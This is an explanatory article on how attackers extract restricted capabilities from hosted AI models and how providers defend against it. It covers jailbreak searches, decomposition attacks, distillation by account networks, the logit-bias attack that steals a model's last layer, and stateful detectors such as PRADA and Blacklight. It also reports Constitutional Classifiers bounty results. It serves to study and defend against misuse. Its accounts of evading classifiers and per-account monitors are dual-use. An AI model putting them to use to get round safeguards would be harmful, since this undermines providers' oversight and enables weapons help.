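# Extracting restricted capabilities from AI models by repeated probing, and defences that use access histories

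## Restricted capabilities, repeated attempts and what a provider can see

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable AI models on their own servers and sell access to them over the internet. Customers send text and get text back but never hold a copy of the model, so the company can withhold some of what the model can do from some or all users. These restricted capabilities can include detailed help with a biological weapon and a full view of the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while it works on a task.

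A user who meets a refusal can ask again in other words or from another account. Probing means sending many varied requests to learn what a safeguard lets through. It is hard to police because each request may look acceptable on its own, even when the series is suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request that asks Claude, the company's model, to act as an expert data analyst and lay out its reasoning in full. Many honest customers might send that request, so a provider can't identify misuse from one copy of it. But if variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is very probably collecting material to train another model.

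### From the account to the answer

A customer opens an account, adds a payment method and receives an API key, a secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. An API is the channel through which programs, rather than people, use a service. The account belongs to an organisation, which may divide its work into workspaces. Each request specifies a model and contains the text to send to it. The provider's servers check the key, count the request against the customer's limits, pass the text to the model and return the answer. People who use a chat website log in instead of sending a key, but their messages are handled in much the same way. Many customers build products on top of the model. An end user types into the customer's app, and the app sends the request under the customer's key, so the provider knows who the customer is but may know nothing about the end user.

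Safeguards sit at several points on this path. The model is trained to decline some requests, and the provider adds safety classifiers, which are separate models or internal detectors that read requests or answers and block prohibited ones. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during the conversation and can add instructions to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a provider checking answers must either hold the text back, which makes the user wait, or release it as it is generated and risk blocking it only after the user has the first part.

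Rate limits come earlier on the path and ignore content. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company sets them per organisation and enforces them with a token bucket, an allowance that shrinks with use and refills continuously up to a maximum. They slow an attacker down, though perhaps less than expected. A sample response in Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* shows an organisation with a limit of 4,000 requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day if sustained. In account review, which comes last, staff and automated systems examine past patterns of use and can warn the account's owner or close the account.

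### What repeated asking can obtain

Some attackers want a particular answer that the model refuses to give. They look for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, or preferably for a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a prohibited area. Failures cost them little and one success is enough. If each attempt gets through with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

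$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts therefore has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attempts, and a 99.3% chance in five thousand. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed than the formula suggests, and one who keeps rephrasing a hopeless idea is less likely to.

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a prohibited task into requests that are each permissible and combines the answers where the provider cannot see. The attacker therefore never needs an answer that would be refused. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the example of fraudsters who seek remote jobs under false identities and ask for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also request. In the attack they model, the attacker uses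 two AI systems. A weak system without safeguards runs on the attacker's own computer, where it writes the sub-questions and later combines the answers. A strong hosted system supplies the knowledge that the weak one lacks.

Sun and colleagues set a strict test for which tasks count, with three conditions: the service must refuse the task when asked for it outright, the attacker's own model must be unable to do it alone, and that model must be able to split it into two or more requests that a safeguard ought to allow individually. A more accurate classifier for single requests does not solve the problem for these tasks, because other people send the same requests for harmless reasons and would be hurt if they were blocked.

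Then there are attackers who want no answer in particular but a great many answers, as training data for a copy. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts $x$, stores each answer $y$, and adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make the teacher's answers more probable, which amounts to minimising

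$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

over the stored pairs. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer then uses the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever scores well. Both methods work through the ordinary request path, without the teacher's parameters. AI companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation is the same procedure without permission from the teacher's owner, usually at scale and by concealed access; Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls it illicit distillation.

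These aims put very different demands on a defence. It has to block every attempt in a search for a jailbreak. It can stop a decomposition attack by blocking any one indispensable part, provided the attacker finds no substitute. Blocking one request from a distiller achieves almost nothing, because distillation depends on the volume of requests that get through over days or weeks. The attacks also leave different traces. A search for jailbreaks tends to leave a run of refusals, a decomposition attack may leave none, and large-scale distillation produces enormous numbers of repetitive requests concentrated on a few skills.

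### How far back and how widely a defence can look

A stateless defence judges each request or conversation alone. Trained refusals are stateless, and so is a classifier that reads only the current request or conversation. A defence that reads a whole conversation still counts as stateless because a chat model receives the earlier turns with each new message, so the defence doesn't need to store them. (Sun and colleagues define it more narrowly, as judging only the current request.) A stateful defence also bases its decision on earlier requests. A rate limit is a crude example, since it keeps a count. OpenAI goes further for GPT-5.6, using both the question and recent account activity to decide whether a question about cybersecurity or biology triggers extra checks.

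A stateful defence uses the access history, which is the record of earlier requests that the provider can connect to a new one, including account, payment, network and timing data. How much this record covers depends on linkage, meaning evidence that two requests or accounts belong to the same actor.

| Span of the history | What links the requests | Where the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Earlier turns arrive with the new message | The user starts a new conversation |
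| One account | Login or key | The user opens another account |
| One organisation | Shared billing, workspaces and keys; identifiers for end users, if the customer sends them | Many people share one customer's key |
| Linked accounts | Shared IP addresses and payment methods, coordinated timing, matching request metadata | The operator varies all of these, or mixes in other people's traffic |
| All traffic at one provider | Similar wording, structure or purpose | Unrelated users ask similar things |
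| Several providers | Indicators that companies exchange | A provider shares nothing, or holds no records |

An organisation's account can carry requests from many end users, which makes the organisation a troublesome unit to track. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stands for one end user. The string should be a hash (a scrambled code) of the person's username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. Both OpenAI and Anthropic leave it to customers whether to send such identifiers. With an identifier, the provider can block one person without cutting off the customer's other users, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes for GPT-5. The same page asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that repeated violations can lead to the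 whole organisation losing access. The provider therefore relies partly on the customer to link a person's requests and accounts, and the customer may be careless about this or, if it is a dishonest reseller, may have a strong incentive not to do it.

At the wider spans, the provider has to infer which attempts are connected. Anthropic says it has linked accounts using signals such as IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and reports from other companies that saw the same actors on their platforms. To find patterns in content, its 2025 description of its safeguards mentions a tool that groups conversations by broad topic, and a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to catch accounts whose conduct looks wrong only in aggregate. All of these methods depend on stored records. Under zero data retention, an arrangement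 that some business customers have, the provider does not store the content of requests and answers, so a monitor cannot compare today's request with last week's.

Sun and colleagues note that a provider can link requests wrongly in two ways. If it splits one attacker's requests into several histories, the attack may get through. If it merges strangers' requests into one history, harmless requests can together look like an attack, and the provider blocks innocent people. Better record-keeping alone does not solve the underlying problem, which is that the provider sees who sends each request but not who later pools the answers.

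### One actor, many accounts

One person or company can register many accounts, which computer scientists call the Sybil problem. Any per-account limit therefore encourages operators to use an account network, a set of accounts that one operator runs so that their requests look unrelated. If a provider reliably bans an account after a thousand suspicious requests, an operator needs a thousand accounts to make a million such requests, so whether the ban stops the operator depends on the price of an account.

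That price can be low. Anthropic describes operators who create accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and who use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A stolen key is especially useful because it comes with a real customer's good history. Attackers can also buy access through a reseller, which sells access to a provider's model with or without permission. People in the trade call unauthorised resellers proxy services or transfer stations. Such a service spreads its clients' requests over all its accounts, so each account's history mixes many clients and contains only part of each client's activity. When the provider bans an account, the operator replaces it. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts.

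Providers try to make it harder to spread an attack across many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, starting limits on the Claude API are partly a measure against fraud and abuse. They rise as an organisation builds up a history of use, so an attacker gets less out of each new account. Brown and colleagues, whose own defence assumes a stable identifier for each user, argue that rotating accounts is a real burden, because the attacker needs new payment and verification details every time, banks' identity rules may get in the way, and the rotation can itself look odd to the provider. This is plausible for a lone attacker but less convincing where a reseller has already overcome these obstacles and spreads the effort and expense over hundreds of clients.

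Formal rules help less than either. UNN's *You can lose access for insulting Claude* (2026) reports that from 12 November 2026 Anthropic's usage policy forbids users to get round a block through other accounts. A Russian news item, *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), adds that the policy bars the resale of subscriptions through proxies and the use of false payment details. Anthropic can cite these clauses when it closes an account, but it has to find the account first.

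### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and attackers hold 100 of them. Its detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers. It will also flag 0.1% of the 999,900 honest accounts, which is about 1,000. Of some 1,090 flagged accounts, then, 90 belong to attackers, or about 8%. In general, if attackers make up a share $\pi$ of accounts, and the detector has a catch rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$ (the share of legitimate accounts that it flags), the share of flags that are right is

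$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Because $\pi$ is tiny, reducing the false positive rate $f$ raises the 8% far more than improving the catch rate does. A perfect catch rate would raise it only to 9%, while cutting $f$ tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is realistic. In October 2026 Anthropic claimed a lower rate for its safeguards against distillation, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. It is unclear from the claim whether the rate is per request or per account, which makes a large difference. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests, independently each time, a customer who sends a thousand requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The calculation is the same as for repeated jailbreak attempts, and it shows why a single flag on a busy account is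 weak evidence of misuse.

The fraction of an account's requests that are harmful is a second base rate. An attacker can lower it by mixing a few harmful requests with many ordinary ones. Brown and colleagues found that their detectors' precision (the share of flags that were correct) fell as this fraction shrank.

Automatically banning every flagged account in the example would remove 90 attackers but also shut out about 1,000 honest customers. Human review is slower but feasible at this size, since reviewing 1,090 accounts at fifteen minutes each takes about 270 hours. A second, independent signal would be better still. If another check with the same error rates were applied only to the flagged accounts, about 81 attackers and one honest customer would remain flagged. Two classifiers that read the same text will not be independent in this way, but a shared payment card or network address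 is a different kind of evidence, which is much of the reason for linking accounts. Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

Providers match the severity of their response to their confidence that a violation occurred. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes automated actions triggered by thresholds, with human reviewers handling edge cases and auditing the automated systems. OpenAI cannot currently lift a complete block on an end user's identifier, and reserves it for high-confidence violations. If an organisation does not have zero data retention, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious cybersecurity traffic exceeds a threshold. A milder response is a delay while an automated check runs. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states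 that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. Anthropic can also require the holder of a suspect account to verify their identity, and bans the account only if they fail. Under these measures, most of the thousand honest customers in the example would lose some time and privacy but keep their access.

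## Copying models by query, and the first detectors that read query histories, 2016–2024

By 2016, several cloud companies were training models on customers' data and selling predictions from them one query (request) at a time. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that someone who could only buy predictions could work out the model itself if it was simple, often for a few cents.

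The easiest case is logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability $p$ of a yes-or-no outcome from $d$ input numbers. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant $b$. The result is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b.$$

The services returned $p$ to many decimal places. A customer could convert it back into log-odds, so each query supplied one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns. If the equations are linearly independent, $d+1$ queries determine the whole model.

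With two input features, that takes three queries. Suppose the service returns 26.9% for the input (0,0), 73.1% for (1,0) and 88.1% for (0,1). The log-odds are −1, 1 and 2. The first answer gives $b=-1$. The second gives $w_1+b=1$, so $w_1=2$, and the third gives $w_2+b=2$, so $w_2=3$. The customer can now calculate any other prediction without paying for it. For example, the input (1,1) has log-odds of $2+3-1=4$, or a probability of 98.2%.

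The attack took 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues trained as targets. At Google's prices, that would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model has, not on how much data it was trained on, so a model that was expensive to build may be no harder to copy than a cheap one. The researchers also attacked their own models on two commercial services. They copied a model of handwritten digits on Amazon's service in 650 queries and 70 seconds, and two decision trees (models made of branching rules) on BigML in 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All these copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

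A provider would have had little to notice. The queries needed to copy a logistic regression can be random and sent in a single batch, because none depends on an earlier answer. Tramèr and colleagues could still build copies that matched the original model's predictions more than 99% of the time when the provider used the obvious remedy of returning only the predicted label, without the probability, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

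### One layer of a large language model

The method is much less exact when the target is a neural network. A network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them, so the equations are not linear and the attacker has to search for a solution numerically. Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to copy a network with 2,225 parameters, or five queries per parameter, before the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. At the same ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would take 500 billion queries, and nobody has shown that the search would succeed at that size.

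Researchers later recovered some small networks almost exactly by changing an input very slightly and measuring how the output changed. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why this fails on commercial language models. These models read tokens (words or fragments of words), which can't be changed slightly. They also contain components that the exact methods can't handle, return rounded numbers, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way.

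They therefore went after the last layer alone. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is called the hidden dimension or width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $M$ to produce one score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = M\,g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of $h$ numbers for the text $x$. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192. The scores therefore can't vary freely. If $h$ were 2 and $l$ were 3, every output would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one flat plane through the origin. Somebody who collected enough outputs would notice the plane and conclude that $h$ is 2. The same reasoning works in thousands of dimensions once the attacker has slightly more than $h$ complete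 lists of scores. These lists also reveal $M$ itself, up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can remove all of this ambiguity through queries, because models with different last layers can give identical outputs.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned complete lists of scores. Several did return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) for the few likeliest tokens, and let customers add a "logit bias", a bonus or penalty that makes a chosen token more or less likely. A customer could use the bias to push any token into the likeliest few, work out its score from the log-probabilities returned, and assemble the full list over many queries. OpenAI permitted a test on five of its models and confirmed that the recovered widths were correct.

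| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attack was cheap but conspicuous, since extracting the layer from ada, the smallest model, took up to 20 million queries. Carlini and colleagues considered a stateful defence, which would cap the number of logit-bias queries about any one prompt. They saw serious drawbacks, because the provider would have to store every customer's queries and, to stop an attacker with many accounts, pool them all, at some risk to privacy.

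OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces instead. At OpenAI, a logit bias still affects which token the model picks but no longer alters the log-probabilities that customers see. Customers noticed the change at once. One wrote in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that it seemed to date from 3 March 2024, and a post in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated it to about 4 March. OpenAI still documents the logit-bias feature.

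After the change, the attack needed more queries but was still possible. Carlini and colleagues also developed a version that needs no log-probabilities and takes 3.7 queries for each score, compared with 0.25 before. Smaller leaks have been found since. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could tell from a single API call which number format a model uses for its scores, so a monitor that looks for suspicious sequences of queries would not catch this leak. They found that OpenAI had moved to a more compact format between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

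### Copying behaviour

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, and no obvious way to extend the method to the layers beneath it. An attacker who wants a working substitute can do without the original's weights by training another model, perhaps with a quite different structure, until it gives similar answers on the tasks that matter. Researchers distinguish between fidelity, which means that the copy matches the original on every possible input, and accuracy, which means that it performs as well in some chosen area. The two aims nearly coincide for a logistic regression, because anyone who has the weights can reproduce the behaviour, but they differ for a chat model. The copying that worries AI companies is distillation, which reproduces a model's behaviour.

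Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, measured how closely an attacker with very little data can copy a model's behaviour. They started with ten real images per category, generated variations by computer, and sent about 100,000 queries in all. Their copy of a handwritten-digit classifier agreed with the original on 97.9% of test images. For a classifier of German traffic signs, the best agreement was 62.5%. Agreement was almost the same whether the service returned probabilities or only labels.

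A provider can remove a logit-bias feature that few customers use, but it can't withhold the model's answers, because they are the product. Its remaining option is to monitor how customers query the model.

### PRADA: an alarm based on distances

Juuti and colleagues built a detector, PRADA, that examines how each client's queries relate to one another rather than whether any single image looks malicious.

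When a client sends an image, the model assigns it a category, such as "7". PRADA then finds the client's nearest stored image in the same category, measured by the straight-line distance between the two images' pixel values. It adds this distance to a running list. To save memory, it stores only images that are far enough from those it already holds.

Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so an honest client's distances should too. An attacker's distances look different. In one attack that Juuti and colleagues tested, the attacker makes each new image by shifting the pixels of an earlier one by a tenth of the brightness range. If every pixel in a 28-by-28 image moves by exactly that much, the new image is always $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ units from the earlier one. The distances therefore cluster at a few values, which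 appear as spikes in the bell curve.

Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for normality. The test computes

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\,d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2},$$

where $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from what a normal sample of that size would look like. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they do not. If it falls below a threshold that the provider has chosen, PRADA raises the alarm.

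On the digit classifier, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught one attack after 120 queries and another after 130. It caught a slower attack after 5,560 queries, soon after the attacker stopped sending random images and began a deliberate search. It raised no false alarms. But even 130 queries is late for such a simple task. Juuti and colleagues estimate that by then their own attack would have produced a copy with 82.9% agreement, using little more than the initial hundred real images.

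PRADA did worse on traffic signs, where it missed one of the four attacks entirely at a threshold that produced no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the rate was that low only because Juuti and colleagues left out one kind of honest client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Those pictures are close together, and the stricter threshold flagged many of them. The 0.1% is also a rate per block of 50 queries. A client who sends 6,000 queries goes through 120 blocks and, if the errors are independent, has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm.

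Juuti and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how PRADA works and adds useless queries until the distances look normal again. They estimated that this adds at least three to ten times the original number of queries. They also acknowledge that an attacker who spreads the queries over enough clients avoids detection entirely. PRADA cannot test a client until it has about a hundred distances, so an attack of 100,000 queries divided among a thousand accounts would barely trigger it.

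### Stores of similar queries

A second family of detectors came from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier gets them wrong. An attacker without access to the model's parameters typically finds one by submitting thousands of versions of the same picture, using each answer to choose the next alteration. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that the provider keep each account's recent queries and look for these near-duplicates.

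A small rotation changes almost every pixel in an image, so an attacker can easily evade a detector that compares pixels. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to convert each image into a short list of numbers, with similar-looking images placed close together. For each new query, the system averages the distance to its nearest neighbours in the account's history. If the average is too small, the provider closes the account and clears the stored history. They judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would use up before succeeding.

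They set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order, and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. It almost certainly would, because the rate applies to each query, so a customer who sends many legitimate queries would eventually be flagged and lose the account. Images in random order are also an easy test, because they include no sequences of related images like those of the approaching car.

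Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed *Blacklight* for attackers who own many accounts and switch when they lose one. It reduces each image to a fingerprint, a small set of scrambled codes computed from samples of the picture. Images that differ only slightly share most of their codes. The system compares each new fingerprint with all those in its store, which it empties every day or two, and rejects the query if the overlap is too large. Because the match depends on the picture, switching accounts doesn't help the attacker.

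The tested attacks needed thousands of queries to succeed. Blacklight detected most of them after two to six queries, and the one it took longest to detect after fewer than 40 on average. Excluding that attack, it flagged more than 90% of all queries. Li and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues' system flagged under 2%, and that attackers who continued after detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against that system but never against Blacklight.

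The comparison is a little unfair to the older design, which clears its store after every alarm and relies on the attacker losing the account. If it flags just under 2% of an attack of 10,000 queries, the attacker loses almost 200 accounts, which matters only if accounts are expensive. Li and colleagues expected few false alarms because they assumed that honest users rarely send nearly identical pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) disputes this, arguing that honest queries can be unexpectedly similar and that a system that compares them one pair at a time will flag them.

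*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) sets out the general design of these systems, which combines a way to describe each query, a store of earlier queries, a distance measure and a threshold. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reported that attackers who adapted to such detectors defeated them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds a check for patterns over time in the model's answers, which may persist when the queries no longer look alike.

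### What does not carry over to chat models

PRADA and the system of Chen and colleagues both keep a separate history for each client, so they rely on the attacker being a single client, or at least on new identities being hard to obtain. That assumption no longer holds, because recent distillation campaigns have used networks of accounts. Blacklight does not need this assumption, but only because an attacker searching for an adversarial example has to send near-copies of one picture.

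Someone copying a model's behaviour is under no such constraint. PRADA works when the attacker lacks real data and has to make it up. *D-ADD* (2025) examined KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the model with genuine photographs from another collection, and found that the distances between queries looked much like an honest client's. Genuine queries are even easier to find for a chat model, since almost any sensible question will do. A distiller may send thousands of requests for the same kind of task, but each is worth paying for only if it returns something new.

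Legitimate traffic, by contrast, can be highly repetitive. A company that uses a chat model to process invoices sends the same instructions all day with a different invoice attached, and a detector of near-duplicates would flag that company long before it flagged a careful distiller. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between texts. PRADA needs a distance measure suited to the type of input, and Li and colleagues left language to future work. Two requests for the same thing can have almost no words in common, so a detector for chat models has to compare meaning, as later systems try to do. Looking for near-duplicates is better suited to detecting the search for a jailbreak than to detecting distillation, because an attacker who keeps rewording one refused request sends many variations of a single query, as does someone making an adversarial example.

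## Jailbreak campaigns against safety classifiers

If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ gives a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in practice some prohibited questions are much harder to get answered than others.

The share of questions an attacker can get answered depends heavily on how much the success rate varies between questions. Suppose one attempt in 500 succeeds on half of the questions and no attempt ever succeeds on the other half. The average success rate is still 0.001 per attempt, but after a thousand attempts at each question the attacker has answers to 43% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every question had the average rate. More attempts cannot raise the share above half.

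*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported how the success of one automated attack grew with the number of attempts. The success rate here is the share of prohibited requests that the model has answered at least once after $N$ attempts at each. Across many models it roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to each model. If $b$ were 0.5 and half the requests had already succeeded, four times as many attempts would raise the share to 71%. With the same independent chance for every request, it would rise to 94%. The curve was regular enough for the researchers to forecast results from a tenth of the samples.

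*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that this is a clean law. It argues that averaging over requests with different chances of success is enough to produce such a curve. A simple case shows why. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of requests still unanswered after $N$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With repeated attempts, the chance that a given request still hasn't succeeded falls exponentially, but the average across requests falls slowly because the hardest requests make up a growing share of those that remain. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide for defenders. It matters more which requests are hardest to jailbreak and whether an attacker can do without them.

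### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's best-known defence against jailbreaks, which adds two safety classifiers to the model's own trained refusals. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explaining school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals.

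A language model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers, some allowed by the developers' rules and some forbidden. Software then translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the developers train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new examples.

The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer as it is generated and estimates, at every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore see text that has been checked without waiting for the full answer, but they keep anything shown before the stop. Neither classifier receives any information about the user's earlier conversations, so the defence is stateless.

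Sharma and colleagues measured what each part of the system contributed by replaying a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break it. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low probably because many participants had altered the questions so much to get them past the safeguards that the answers were no longer harmful.

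### The bounty and the public demonstration

Those people were taking part in a bounty programme in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find one technique that worked on all ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader accepted an answer if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model would give.

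None of the 113 submissions answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no submission answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, but caution that this relies on participants' own reports of their time. Many of the better submissions exploited the grader by asking a more innocuous question or by drawing out an answer so long that it was bound to include some of the listed details.

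The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time that even a technique that works on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly every step. In their illustrative model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps in a ten-step process would then be 0.6%.

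That calculation overstates the strength of the defence because it assumes that all steps are independent and equally hard. In the bounty, more than 30 submissions got an answer to the easiest question, but only four got an answer to the hardest. An attacker who gets six of the ten answers from one model could also look for the other four elsewhere. Willison's objection therefore has some merit, although the value of a partial jailbreak depends on which answers are missing.

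A more serious weakness of the result is that the system the participants attacked was too restrictive to sell, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules used in the bounty, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

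In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a model guarded by classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the model over a week, spending about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

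The demonstration differed from real misuse in two ways that helped the attackers. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same target. Anthropic notes that in normal service it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers to close any gaps it found.

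### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) returned to the design with separate input and output classifiers, tuned to refuse few enough requests for commercial use. In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning techniques that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

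The design was flawed because each classifier judged one side of the exchange without seeing the other. A disguised answer can look harmless without the prompt that set up the disguise. However, disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one technique reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another reduced it only to 49%, so attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

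The first change was to use an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found high-risk vulnerabilities, but the safeguard needed 50% more compute. The second change was to have a lightweight classifier read every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only triggers a second check.

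The last change made the first stage almost free. While a model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness:

$$p_{\text{harmful}} = \sigma(W\cdot\psi + b),$$

where $\psi$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

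In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide how to handle it. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier overlap less than those of two text-reading classifiers, so combining their scores is more useful.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of which answered all eight questions | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Extra computing (older design = 100) |
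|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computing. Anthropic says it adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in false refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which makes the drop about a third, and the two systems without a probe refused less often.

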